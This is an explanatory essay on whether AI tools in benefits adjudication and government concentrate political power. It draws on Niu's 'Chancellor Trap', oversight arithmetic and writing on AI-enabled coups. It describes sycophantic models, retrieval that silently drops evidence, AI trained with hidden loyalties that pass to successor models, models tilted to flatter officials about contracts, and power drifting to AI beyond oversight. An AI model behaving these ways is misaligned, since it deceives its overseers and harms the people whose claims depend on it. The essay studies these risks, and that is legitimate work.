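# Do AI Intermediaries in Decision Loops Concentrate or Distribute Political Power?

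## What an AI intermediary is and what it means for power to concentrate

An AI intermediary is an AI system that carries, selects, rewrites or acts on what passes between citizens and an institution, or between officials and the record they base decisions on. A chatbot that helps someone word a complaint to a city council is one, and so is the program that summarises the complaint for the council's staff. Humans have always done this kind of work. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) counts elected representatives and political parties among the intermediaries that democracies rely on, since citizens cannot deliberate on everything all the time. Researchers disagree about whether political power will collect in fewer hands or spread when software takes over part of this work, and a good part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

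### A benefits claim, from filing to appeal

An American care worker who quits because her night shifts are dangerously short-staffed might claim unemployment benefits from her state. She qualifies, roughly, if she earned enough in the relevant period and left the job through no fault of her own. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. The agency notifies the employer, who may dispute her account. An adjudicator questions both sides about any differences in their accounts, which can take weeks, and then decides the claim. Either side can appeal and get a hearing before an administrative law judge.

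With AI systems along that path, the care worker tells her story to an agent, which is a language model (a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to produce more of it) with tools that let it open a website, fill in a form and send it. Because it acts for her, it is a citizen-side agent. This part of the path is the least settled. Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the ‘human relationship’* (2025) describes an agent that fills in benefit applications from a county's databases, but its user is the caseworker, who checks the form before it goes in. Propel, a company that makes an app for benefit recipients, asks in *How should AI agents help people manage benefits* whether agents should complete and submit food-stamp applications themselves. It answers that much of this is technically feasible, but that nobody has given the states a principled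 way to decide.

At the agency, an institution-side system sorts and summarises the claim. According to Novatio Solutions' *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026), a vendor's press release, Utah has software that questions claimants in conversation, then writes summaries, timelines and legal pointers for the adjudicator. Next, a model drafts the decision and an official signs it, a step Nevada has adopted for appeals. In The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, officials say that a Google-run tool can turn the hearing record, the documents and the relevant law into a ruling in five minutes. A referee, the state employee who conducts the hearing, must then review and sign the ruling. The state does not require the claimant's consent, and *Wrong answers, faster*,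 an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, complains that claimants cannot opt out.

Suppose the summary omits her remark about staffing, the draft treats her as having quit without good reason, and the official signs it. Her agent compares the letter with what she filed, finds the remark missing, and appeals. This is an example of contestation, which means challenging a decision, or the rule behind it, through a channel that can change it.

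A decision loop is the cycle in which people make claims, an institution decides, the decision takes effect, and people respond or appeal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides any control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, which fits the agency well. The agency senses through the claim file, so a bad summary is a sensing failure, and everyone downstream can do their work properly and still get the care worker's case wrong. Chin and colleagues also hold that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. For example, the agency's director may control the backlog very well while the referee loses control of individual rulings.

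Intermediaries can also occupy other places in the loop. Some come at the start, where people find out what they are entitled to. *RADAR* (2026) cites a survey in which 21% of Australians reported using generative AI to find information about government services. Others help people put a grievance into a form that an office will recognise, and *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classes language models as political intermediaries in this sense. Still others would deal with collective decisions rather than individual cases. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* discusses "digital twins", personalised models of a citizen's political preferences that could take part in collective decisions on the citizen's behalf. A care worker who loses her appeal may want the law on short-staffed workplaces changed, and a digital twin would then stand between her and the legislature.

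### Power over people, and authority on paper

Lazar (2024) distinguishes "power to" from "power over" in *Automatic Authorities*. Power to is the ability to get things done. The care worker's agent increases hers, and Lazar sees promise in language models for people who cannot afford professional expertise. A has power over B if A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do, by affecting B's prospects, changing B's options, or influencing what B believes and wants.

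Lazar measures one party's power over others along three dimensions. Degree is how substantial and robust the effects on a person are. Scope is how much of that person's life and how many of their choices the power reaches. Concentration is how many people the party has such power over. Small effects can matter a lot when concentration is high. For example, in an evenly divided electorate, someone who can shift each voter by a fraction of a per cent may settle the election.

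For a drafting tool like Nevada's, degree is high, at least for a household living on the benefit, and scope is narrow, since the tool touches one programme. The main change is in concentration. A referee with an odd reading of the law used to affect only her own cases, while an odd reading built into the tool can affect every appeal in the state. A shared tool could have the benefit of ending the "benefits roulette" that Magesh and colleagues mention, in which the outcome may depend more on the adjudicator than on the facts. But it would do so by applying one reading of the law to every appeal, which also concentrates power, so consistency and concentration are hard to separate.

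Lazar identifies A by asking who effectively controls the system. If the people who design or deploy it do, they hold the power and the system is their tool. If it runs on its own learning, at a speed and scale beyond their control, then perhaps the system itself exercises power, and he thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT are already fairly clear cases. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) instead assumes that an AI agent has no interest of its own in consolidating authority, and so focuses on whoever designs and configures it. This second description seems to fit a benefits tool better if the agency using it can rewrite it or switch it off, but not if nobody there notices what the tool is doing.

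Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They show how an overloaded superior ends up rubber-stamping a better-informed subordinate's proposals. Nevada's referee has formal authority, but how much real authority she keeps depends on what Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, calls the verification gap, the difference between what an overseer signs and what she can check.

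In Nevada, a ruling took roughly ten minutes to several hours without the tool. With it, the draft takes five minutes and the review another ten to thirty, so the total is fifteen to thirty-five minutes. The tool therefore saves no time on the quickest cases, but on the long ones a referee who might have spent hours with the file now spends half an hour at most. Some of the time saved was spent typing, but some was presumably spent reading, and a referee who skips the reading has to trust the draft.

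### Three balances

"Does AI concentrate power?" has no single answer for the care worker's claim, because at least three different contests are going on.

One is between citizens and the state, and here her agent helps her. It can find the omission and write a competent appeal at a price she can afford, which used to take a lawyer or a patient relative. The gain may be uneven. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) warns that richer people could buy better agents, and that offices might redesign their services around agents, which would disadvantage everyone without one.

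Power can also shift between the executive and other officials and branches. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025), which is about the American presidency, starts from the premise that the real limit on presidential power "has always been practical, not constitutional" (quoted in DiNapoli 2026). No president can supervise every official. The head of a benefits agency faces the same limit on a smaller scale, and until now had to persuade or retrain referees one by one. A head who can have a single instruction in the drafting tool changed has much less persuading to do. Legislators may lose power too. Nevada state senator Dina Neal sponsored a bill to increase oversight of the state's AI, but it failed, and the agency went ahead with its tool.

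The last is between governments and the companies that supply them. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending and informs American bail decisions. Before such software, nobody could influence bail across many jurisdictions except through legislatures and courts. The head of the company behind COMPAS could do it by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises a much more extreme concern about companies that develop their own intelligence analysis and cyberweapons without the checks that bind a state.

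Unemployment insurance is a milder case. Google runs Nevada's appeals tool, and Utah's fact-finding assistant uses Google's Gemini model. *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (Axios, 2026) reports that New Hampshire officials are working with Gemini on how people start a claim. Google is therefore the supplier in three states, at a different point in the decision loop in each. This does not show that Google steers any outcome, and Nevada's contract leaves the encryption keys with the state. Still, Neal's complaint that such partnerships are "almost becoming a monopoly on who controls data" is about this balance of power, and making appeals faster or fairer would not address it.

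A single system can therefore both distribute and concentrate power. If the care worker's agent also runs on Gemini, it strengthens her against the agency, but it also adds to the number of people, inside and outside the agency, who depend on one company. The agency's choice of model matters too. In Colorado, Magesh and colleagues built their assistant for adjudicators on open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned numbers (the weights) so that others can run the models on machines they control. This allowed Colorado to keep the claims data inside its own secure environment, as it required. An adjudicator might see little difference between such a system and one that a vendor hosts, but it puts the state in a much stronger bargaining position with suppliers.

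Some writers also count AI itself as one of the parties competing for power. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) maps shifts of power among people, the state, enterprises and AI. Whether AI needs to be counted as a fourth party depends on Lazar's test of effective control.

### The parts of a system, and the rights over them

Understanding who controls an intermediary requires knowing a little about how it is built. The language model is only one component. The organisation that deploys it usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that is sent to the model with every request and that users do not normally see. An instruction such as "Treat a resignation as voluntary unless the claimant documents a safety complaint" would have serious consequences for the care worker. Retrieval is a search step that selects documents from a larger collection for the model to use in its draft. During testing,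 Nevada's tool sometimes failed to gather information from all the appeal documents and sometimes referred to the wrong state law; the agency's director says both faults are fixed.

A language model on its own retains nothing between sessions. Stored memory is a separate record that the surrounding software keeps and later feeds back to the model. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways to decide what to store and retrieve: programmers fix the rules in advance, the model decides case by case under instructions, or developers train the model to manage its own store.

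Three control rights attach to these parts.

An intermediary's memory is the information it stores about people, past dealings and past decisions, and can use later. Whoever holds the right to that memory decides what the system keeps about the care worker, who may use it, and whether she can take it elsewhere.

Inspection is the ability to see what information and instructions a system received, what it left out, and why it produced a result. It would let the care worker or the referee discover that the staffing remark never reached the draft.

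Rule-changing is the ability to alter a system's instructions, model, permissions or terms of use. The person who can rewrite that line about resignations has this ability, whatever their official position.

A party can hold some of these rights without holding the others. A user may be able to view or delete some of what an assistant remembers, but *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that users of current products can rarely trace where a derived memory came from. In the benefits loop, the agency might control the memory and the vendor might have the power to replace the model, while the claimant has only a right of appeal.

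Four views of where all this leads divide the literature:

1. Power moves to the systems that prepare decisions, because, as Niu argues, the layer that filters the record and writes the draft gains effective control while formal sign-off stays where it was.
2. Power moves to whoever owns or commands the AI, with the dictator in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), who no longer needs a coalition of supporters to administer the state, as the extreme case.
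3. Power spreads to citizens, who gain the kind of help with forms, appeals, campaigns and policy proposals that used to require money or staff.
4. The direction depends on who controls the system and on what terms, a position close to that of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), where neither concentrated nor widely diffused AI is automatically safe and the consequences turn on accountability, contestable decisions and the practical distribution of authority.

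## The view that power moves to the systems that prepare decisions

A Chinese emperor could dismiss any official, but he could not read every report from his provinces. Other people sorted the reports, chose which ones he saw first and suggested replies. Niu argues that an institution that uses AI to prepare its decisions is in a similar position, and distinguishes *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the capacity to process information. These roughly match formal and real authority. In the "Chancellor Trap", the ruler keeps the right to decide while the capacity to process information builds up among whoever prepares the ruler's papers.

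Some Chinese ministers schemed to get into this position. In Niu's account, modern officials mostly give up control voluntarily, because they have more cases than they can read and the tool is fast. A benefits agency could therefore lose control of its own decisions without anyone doing anything wrong.

### Three dynasties and three parts of an AI system

Niu takes one episode from each of three dynasties and matches it to a component of a modern AI system.

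The Qin episode is about the danger of telling the truth. The chancellor Zhao Gao wanted to revolt and needed to know which officials would oppose him, so he brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The Second Emperor laughed and asked the officials around him what they saw. Some said nothing, some agreed with Zhao Gao, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted the ones who had said deer. Presumably everyone at court knew it was a deer. But they now also knew that contradicting the chancellor could lead to prosecution, and the emperor had lost his best source of information about Zhao Gao.

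The modern counterpart is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and developers adjust the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people comparing answers like confidence and agreement, training penalises awkward corrections, much as Zhao Gao penalised the word "deer". Niu cites experiments in which language models agreed with users who stated mistaken views, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

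This comparison has a problem, because Zhao Gao's officials flattered the chancellor at the emperor's expense, while a sycophantic model's output flatters whoever is typing. If Nevada's referee hints that she expects to deny a claim, she may get a persuasive denial. This is bad for the claimant and may make the referee overconfident, but it gives her own leanings more influence over the ruling. Niu also predicts that a model's answers will vary more with the wording of the request than with the facts on record. If so, whoever writes the standing instructions, such as the line about resignations in the system prompt, has a lot of influence.

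After the An Lushan rebellion, the Tang emperors used eunuchs of the inner court as messengers to get military orders to regional commanders faster than the regular civil service could. The eunuchs who served as Commissioner for Privy Affairs gradually gained control over the routing of reports, deciding which to put before the emperor and which to hold back. They could greatly influence his decisions without forging anything, for example by holding back news of a famine until he had approved a military campaign.

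Niu compares the commissioners to retrieval, the search step that selects documents for the model. A typical system turns the query and each document into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the language model the few documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Suppose the care worker's file has forty documents and the tool retrieves ten. An email from her manager about gaps in the night rota might rank eleventh because it never mentions her resignation. The draft would then be written without it, and nothing on the referee's screen would show that it was left out. Nevada's tool had a broadly similar fault in testing.

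Niu suspects that retrieval also pushes out unusual legal arguments in particular, because they may match the standard query poorly. This is plausible, but the support comes from research on bias in search engines, and Niu does not measure the effect in any legal or government system.

The Ming episode shows how a draft turns into a decision. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of prime minister to take all executive power himself. He still had the paperwork, however, and the dynasty eventually developed a Grand Secretariat, whose members read incoming documents and attached a slip with a proposed reply. The emperor could approve the reply in red ink or write his own. According to the official history of the Ming, "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves".

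The counterpart here is a language model that writes drafts. Approving a draft takes a signature, while rejecting it means going back to the file, working out the right answer and writing that up. The difference grows when the draft is fluent and its citations are properly formatted, because it then looks reliable even when it is wrong. Niu's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case in which a lawyer filed a brief with precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Looking up each precedent would have exposed the problem, but the tool seemed to save the lawyer that kind of work.

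Niu adds that blame pushes officials the same way. Officials who follow the tool can often blame it for a mistake, but they lack that excuse if they override it. Yet the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* took the whole professional penalty for following ChatGPT, so signing a tool's draft may not always be the safer choice. People would presumably check drafts more if their institution reliably punished them for signing bad ones.

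All three stories come from historians who served a later dynasty and may have had reasons to make ministers and eunuchs look bad. Niu also chose them because they separate the three mechanisms clearly. They make the argument easier to follow, but they are not evidence of how often the same thing happens in a modern agency.

### How many decisions the preparer settles

How far real authority moves depends on how much the overseer can check. Aghion and Tirole have a simple model of this. Let E be the probability that the official learns enough about a case to judge it for herself. Let e be the probability that the preparer, who in their model is a subordinate and here is a drafting tool, has a workable proposal. When the official knows the case, she decides. When she does not and there is a proposal, she accepts it, because on average it is better than nothing. The preparer's proposal therefore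 prevails with probability

(1 − E)e.

Take an official who signs 500 drafts a day and has time to check 25, so E = 0.05. Suppose the tool produces a workable draft 90% of the time, so e = 0.9. The tool then settles 85.5% of the cases, since (1 − 0.05) × 0.9 = 0.855, and the official settles 5%. In the remaining 9.5%, neither produces an answer, and in the model nothing happens. The official still has the sole right to decide every case and signs everything that leaves the office.

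Suppose that 20 of each day's 500 drafts are slanted, for instance because the tool treats everyone who quit over staffing as having quit without good reason. If the official picks her 25 at random, she will see 25 × 20/500 = 1 slanted draft a day on average, and the other 19 will go out under her name. On about 35% of days she will see none. When she does see one, it will probably look like an ordinary mistake. Over a five-day week she would expect to see five drafts with the same fault, and could spot the pattern if she kept notes. Spot checks can therefore reveal a persistent slant, but by then about 95 other people will have received the wrong letter.

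One might hope that better tools would solve this, but they also give people less reason to check. Aghion and Tirole allow for the two parties' interests to overlap. Let α be the probability that the preparer's proposal is also what the official would have chosen, and let B be the value to her of getting the decision she would have made with full knowledge of the case. If she checks, she gets B. If she does not, she gets eαB on average. Checking is therefore worth

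B(1 − eα).

With a poor tool (e = 0.6 and α = 0.8), this comes to 0.52B. With a good one (e = 0.9 and α = 0.96, which fits 20 slanted drafts in 500), it is 0.136B, or about a quarter as much. If a check takes half an hour either way, a sensible official will do fewer of them as the tool improves. Niu also describes lower vigilance as a rational response to a system that rarely fails. The total number of errors may well fall, but fewer people are looking for the ones that remain.

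In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior loses some control when subordinates have real authority but gains from their initiative, because people work harder on proposals they expect to go through. Software does not offer this benefit, since overruling a language model does not discourage it. Apart from the effort checking takes, an agency therefore has less reason to limit its checks on an AI tool than on a human clerk.

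The office with 500 drafts is an extreme case. Nevada's referees have to review every draft, and they have heard the parties themselves, so their E must be well above 0.05. But E could fall even if the tool stayed the same. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that increase a subordinate's real authority, and Nevada would increase both if it raised each referee's quota because the tool saves time.

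### From caseworkers to system designers

Software was moving decisions away from front-line officials long before language models existed. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called police officers, teachers and caseworkers "street-level bureaucrats", and argued that their choices about individuals add up to what a policy is in practice. In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers had changed this kind of work. In a "screen-level bureaucracy", officials still handled each case, but a program structured what they did. In a "system-level bureaucracy", the computer handled ordinary cases from start to finish, as it did with Dutch student grants and speeding fines. Discretion had moved to the people who turned the statute into software, who had to decide once, for everybody, what a vague term meant.

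Hartzog and Silbey (2025) make a similar claim about newer systems in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They argue that AI delegates moral choices to its developers. Citing the legal scholar Ari Waldman, they say that decisions move to the design stage, and so from people with expertise in healthcare, for example, to people with expertise in coding. One of their examples is an AI filter that selects which medical bills an insurer will cover. The patient finds out that she has to pay more, but probably not whether there was a good reason. Staff who no longer apply the rule themselves also get fewer chances to notice that the rule is bad or that this patient should be an exception.

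The same essay gives a reason to expect the verification gap to widen over time. When a tool is usually right, employees practise less and newcomers stop learning the job from the people before them. When it is wrong, employees spend their time finding and fixing its mistakes. Hartzog and Silbey think the institution loses expertise either way. E in the formula can therefore change over time. A referee who has written hundreds of rulings can probably tell quite quickly when a draft is wrong, but in ten years the agency may employ only referees who have never written a ruling.

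Hartzog and Silbey conclude that current AI systems are a "death sentence" for civic institutions, even when people use them as intended. In a response whose abstract appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, the legal scholar Andrew Perlman argues that they implicitly compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, rather than as they do. His argument has some force for unemployment insurance, where delays were long and adjudicators inconsistent before anyone used AI, and where a tool might take discretion away from someone who was using it badly. But Perlman's objection is about whether institutions get worse, and control can move to a system even when that system does a better job than the people it replaces.

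In the system-level bureaucracy of 2002, programmers who automated speeding fines had to write the rules down, so somebody could find the line that set the amount. When a language model drafts a decision, its reading of "good reason" for quitting a job comes from training on enormous amounts of text, and it is possible that nobody at the agency or the vendor ever chose it. Kingsmith (2026) argues in *From rule of law to rule of algorithm* that earlier systems classified and ranked citizens, while generative AI constructs the informational environment in which they act. For the care worker, this environment could include the letter that explains the decision and the chatbot that tells her whether an appeal is worth the trouble.

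### Evidence from ten democracies

Legislatures rarely inspect agencies case by case. They mostly rely on complaints, news stories and lawsuits to draw attention to failures, which political scientists call fire alarms. Niu worries that administrations with good digital systems absorb errors before any alarm goes off. If so, the public should learn of fewer AI failures as a country's administration becomes more digital, whether or not fewer occur.

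Niu tests this with annual data on ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu measures public failure with the AI Incident Database, which collects AI-related incidents and controversies from media reports and other public sources. The main outcome is whether the database has at least one incident for a country in a given year. The measure of digitisation is the previous year's score on the United Nations' Online Service Index, which rates the scope and sophistication of a state's digital services. The lag removes one year of data and leaves 80 observations. The models compare each country with itself over time and allow for a steady trend across the years. Niu also describes controls for income, urbanisation and high-technology exports.

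| Outcome | Predictor | Coefficient (standard error) | Observations | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any incident, linear probability model | Online services | −1.004 (0.498) | 80 | 10% level |
| Any incident, conditional logit | Online services | −6.337 (3.190) | 48 | 5% level |
| Incidents per million people (log) | Online services | −0.018 (0.124) | 80 | None |
| Concentration of AI talent (log) | Human capital | 0.492 (0.261) | 80 | 10% level |

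In the linear model, a rise of 0.1 in online services on the UN's 0-to-1 scale goes with a fall of about ten percentage points in the probability of a recorded incident. In the logit model, the same rise goes with a fall of almost half in the odds. These are large effects, but the estimates are shaky. In both models the coefficient is only about twice its standard error, so the logit's better significance level probably reflects how the software calculates it more than stronger evidence. The logit also uses only six countries, because the method drops any country that had an incident every year or never had one. And because the UN publishes its index every two years, the annual panel contains fewer than 80 independent readings of it. Niu calls the exercise a "plausibility probe" and treats the statistics as suggestive.

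The null result on incident rates is important to Niu's argument. Niu reasons that if digital administration made AI safer, there should be fewer incidents per person even in the years when some became public. Online services do not predict that, so Niu concludes that they affect whether any failures become public. This inference seems weak. A filter that keeps some failures out of the news should also lower the number reported in years when others get through, so both explanations have trouble accounting for the null result. Niu also describes the rate model as covering only years with an incident, yet lists all 80 observations for it. Some of those country-years must have had no incident, because otherwise the other models would have had no variation to explain. If the rate model includes those years, it is even harder to see why online services would reduce the number of years with incidents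 but leave the overall rate unchanged.

Niu accepts that the data cannot rule out the possibility that digitised states are simply safer, since an administration that prevents failures and one that hides them will both have a clean public record. As evidence against this explanation, Niu points to Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where harm built up for long periods in highly digitised states. These cases show that a state can have a clean record while serious harm is occurring, but not how often this happens, because Niu picked them knowing that they had gone wrong. A measure of failure that does not depend on publicity would help, such as the share of decisions that judges overturn on appeal. If that share held steady while recorded incidents fell, the case for hidden failures would be much stronger.

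The database includes an incident only if someone has documented it publicly, so the data partly measure press coverage. In the cross-country comparison in Niu's appendix, larger populations are associated with more visibility, and coordinated market economies such as Germany's are about 30 percentage points less likely to have a recorded incident than liberal ones such as Britain's. Most liberal market economies are in English-speaking countries, so some of this gap may reflect which newspapers the database's contributors read. The main models remove fixed differences between countries, but not changes within them over time. If a country's newspapers lost staff in the same years that its services went online, the result would look just like the Chancellor Trap.

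Neither variable measures the mechanism closely either. The database covers AI failures in general, including those of private companies, and the index measures online services rather than whether officials sign drafts that a model wrote. For most of the period, hardly any officials could have signed such drafts. The findings are compatible with Niu's theory, but the history and the arithmetic of checking support it much more strongly.

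### Whether a system without aims can hold power

Zhao Gao wanted to overthrow his emperor, and the Tang eunuchs had interests of their own. A tool that drafts benefit rulings has no aims, so it sounds odd to say that it holds power.

*The Digital Gorilla*, which counts some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, argues that people came to treat companies and states as actors because they had to bargain with them, regulate them and hold them to account, without deciding whether a company has a mind. It therefore proposes a functional test, under which something is an actor if others have to organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. Markets do not qualify, because they have no clear boundaries and produce no decisions that anyone could attribute to them.

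The test may be too broad. Drivers organise their behaviour around traffic lights, respond to what they show and cannot override them, but few people would call a traffic light a centre of power. *The Digital Gorilla* adds further criteria, including opacity and being hard to remove from the institutions that rely on the system. Its own examples still differ in how well they qualify. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to assign school-leavers' grades, then abandoned it after a public outcry, so the government could override that system when it had to. The Department for Work and Pensions paused only parts of its fraud-detection software, which wrongly flagged about 200,000 benefit claims, and kept using the underlying logic. The department's software seems a better candidate for an actor than the grading algorithm.

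The paper also describes AI's legitimacy as borrowed. People accept its outputs because an institution has delegated a task to it, and because it seems neutral and efficient. A government that fails can explain itself, apologise and reform, but a drafting tool needs humans to do this for it. The tool's authority can therefore collapse quickly, so it looks less secure than a chancellor's.

Niu's argument does not depend on treating the tool as an actor. In the office with 500 drafts, 19 people a day lose money they were entitled to, whether the slant comes from malice or from a quirk of training. The formula also gives the same result in both cases once E and e are given. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate's motives affect how hard he works on his proposals, and therefore e. A drafting tool doesn't choose how hard to work, but its drafts can still differ from what the official would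 have chosen, so α can be below 1 even if the tool has no aims, as it can with an ambitious subordinate.

A eunuch who controls the emperor's post can use it to get rid of his critics, but a drafting tool with a fixed slant has no aims and does nothing to protect the slant. An official who notices the slant can therefore try to get it corrected. This may still be difficult because the agency has come to depend on the tool. As *The Digital Gorilla* points out, organisations redesign their procedures around a system and staff build their skills around it, until removing it would disrupt everything else.

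Here, the result of Lazar's test of effective control depends on what people at the agency and the vendor know. If a manager or an engineer understands how the tool treats complaints about staffing and can change it, that person has the real authority and exercises it through the tool. If nobody understands how the tool treats these complaints, the referee has lost real authority without anyone else gaining it.

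## The view that power moves to whoever owns or commands the AI

If the head of the benefits agency is the only person who understands the drafting tool and can change it, she gains the real authority that the referees lose. Several researchers think AI will mostly shift power this way, towards whoever can give the systems orders, and that the shift could become extreme with more capable AI.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* applies "extreme" to an enduring and severe loss of power by most people in the world. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which a handful of people make all the important decisions. The world is a long way from either. By her count, no country earns more than a quarter of global GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. An unemployment office in Nevada is a tiny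 case, but the underlying worry, that obedient software could do jobs that used to need willing people, applies to an office as well as an army.

### Seizing a state with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways a small group might take over a government: AI loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable AI. The 80,000 Hours profile discusses how each might work.

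An army might train its AI systems to obey the head of state instead of the law. A head of state who lost an election could then order the systems to keep him in power, and there might be no human officer in a position to refuse.

An AI system with a hidden loyalty would behave normally, like a human spy, while serving someone else's ends. If AI models help to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, eventually to systems that the military and the civil service had bought in good faith. The loyalty would be especially hard to detect if the company responsible had much better AI than the testers.

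Exclusive access matters most if AI starts to automate AI research. Each generation of systems would then speed up work on the next, and the first developer to automate it might pull far ahead. With a big enough lead, a company or government might hack its opponents' military systems or out-plan and out-persuade them. The profile says that the last idea sounds like science fiction.

Milder versions of all three could occur in a benefits agency. The agency's head could write a system prompt that ranks her own guidance above the statute. A supplier could train its model to give slightly too favorable answers when an official asks whether to renew the contract. The supplier could also keep its best model for its own lawyers and sell the state an older one.

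Nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup, so this part of the literature reasons from what past coups have needed. Mature democracies almost never have coups, and democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship. But the profile notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power, because they persuaded other forces to stay out of it. Coups seem to depend heavily on who cooperates, but it is much less clear how far AI would change that in a country with strong institutions.

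### Officials who can refuse, delay or leak

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even a totalitarian state has to staff its security forces with humans, who can refuse. Civil servants can resist in milder ways, by reading an order narrowly, delaying the paperwork, or calling a journalist.

The same paper explains why governments will want to replace such people. AI systems, if the government really controls them, do not take bribes, build independent power bases or object on grounds of conscience. A minister could reasonably welcome all of this, but the objections and the independent power bases are also part of what restrains the minister.

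Suppose the agency's head wants to deny claims from workers who went on strike wherever there is a pretext. If thirty referees write the rulings, she has to tell all thirty. If each independently has a 5% chance of refusing openly or leaking the order, the chance that none does is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If she can get the same result by adding a line to the system prompt, she might need only three people's help, and the chance that none of them refuses openly or leaks is 0.95³, or about 86%.

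These numbers are made up, and real officials influence one another. One refusal may encourage others, or one sacking may frighten everybody. Still, the calculation shows why the number of people a ruler depends on matters, even if none is especially brave.

Nevada's referees still have to sign the rulings, so they might notice a run of odd drafts about strikers. But each referee would see only the drafts in her own cases, not the instruction behind them. Niu's verification gap therefore also helps anyone who wants to steer an agency from the top, because whoever commands the tool controls the rulings if referees sign whatever it produces.

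Discretion also has drawbacks. An official who can stall an unlawful order can also stall a lawful reform, or do favours for friends. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run largely by AI might have less petty corruption and better public services. Many officials have also carried out terrible orders without complaint. The protection officials provide is hard to measure, partly because a ruler who expects them to refuse an order may never give it, leaving no refusal to count.

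### States that can do without their citizens

Citizens in general are in a similar position to officials, because states need them too. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep a government roughly in line with what they want. One is explicit, such as voting. The other is implicit. The government depends on people's work, taxes and military service, so it has reasons to educate them, keep them healthy and avoid provoking them too far. The paper suggests the implicit pressure may matter more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

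The argument then goes as follows. Workers receive around 60% of American GDP, a share that has stayed stable for over a century, and most governments rely on taxes from their citizens. If AI does most of the work, the tax revenue comes from AI profits instead. If AI also does most of the policing and fighting, the government no longer has to worry much about what its soldiers' families think. It can still choose to treat people well, but it has less to lose by neglecting them. The companies that pay the taxes can use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which makes the trend harder to reverse.

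The closest thing to evidence comes from "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income instead of broad taxation. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, cites research that finds consistently weaker democratic accountability in such states. That research is empirical, but it studies oil income rather than AI. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found its oil, and it has remained one. A rich democracy that automates its economy could turn out more like Norway than like a Gulf monarchy, although Norway still needs its people to work.

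Pensioners are another awkward case for the theory. They do little paid work and few of them could fight, but politicians court them because they vote. Voting can evidently give people influence even when they have little economic leverage. A defender of the theory could answer that pensioners benefit from living among workers the state does need.

In an interview with Hadshar, Zershaaneh Qureshi raised a version of this objection, doubting that a country like the United States would take back rights that people had campaigned for over decades. Hadshar doesn't expect it to. In her scenario, elections continue, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems from the big technology companies. Candidates compete to offer the most generous handouts, and voters, who are getting richer, go along with it. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy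 and investment. The parties use the decisive AI intermediary before anyone votes. Outsiders would find this difficult to detect, because turnout and incomes might look healthy and elections might still happen on schedule.

*Gradual Disempowerment* only partly supports the view that owners gain power, because it gives better reasons to think that citizens would lose power than to think that any particular human would keep it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the debate focuses too much on small groups of humans, when a lot of power might pass to the AI systems themselves. AI could do so much work so quickly that nobody could oversee it, and politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. The agency's head could face this problem too. Once she has replaced the referees who understood the files, few people can tell her whether the tool is following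 her instructions.

### Three dynamics and four sources of power

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours groups the dangers into three dynamics: power grabs, economic forces and what she calls epistemic interference.

Power grabs are the takeovers described above. Economic forces include citizens' loss of leverage and the possibility that one company or country monopolises advanced AI and outgrows everyone else until it owns nearly everything. Epistemic interference covers anything that stops people from understanding what is happening and organising against it. Companies may hide what their systems can do, events may move too fast to follow, and AI advisers may favour the interests of the firms that made them. A quirk in training could cause this bias even if nobody intended it.

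Each dynamic makes the others worse. Wealth buys political influence, control of a government brings wealth and control over information, and confused citizens don't resist either concentration of power. The profile illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which supplies the systems for a council that governs American AI. Apex's systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and determine what information reaches its other members. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal fails. Apex could seize control openly but doesn't need to. It has the same hold over the council that Niu's chancellors had over the emperor, except that here a few executives knowingly benefit.

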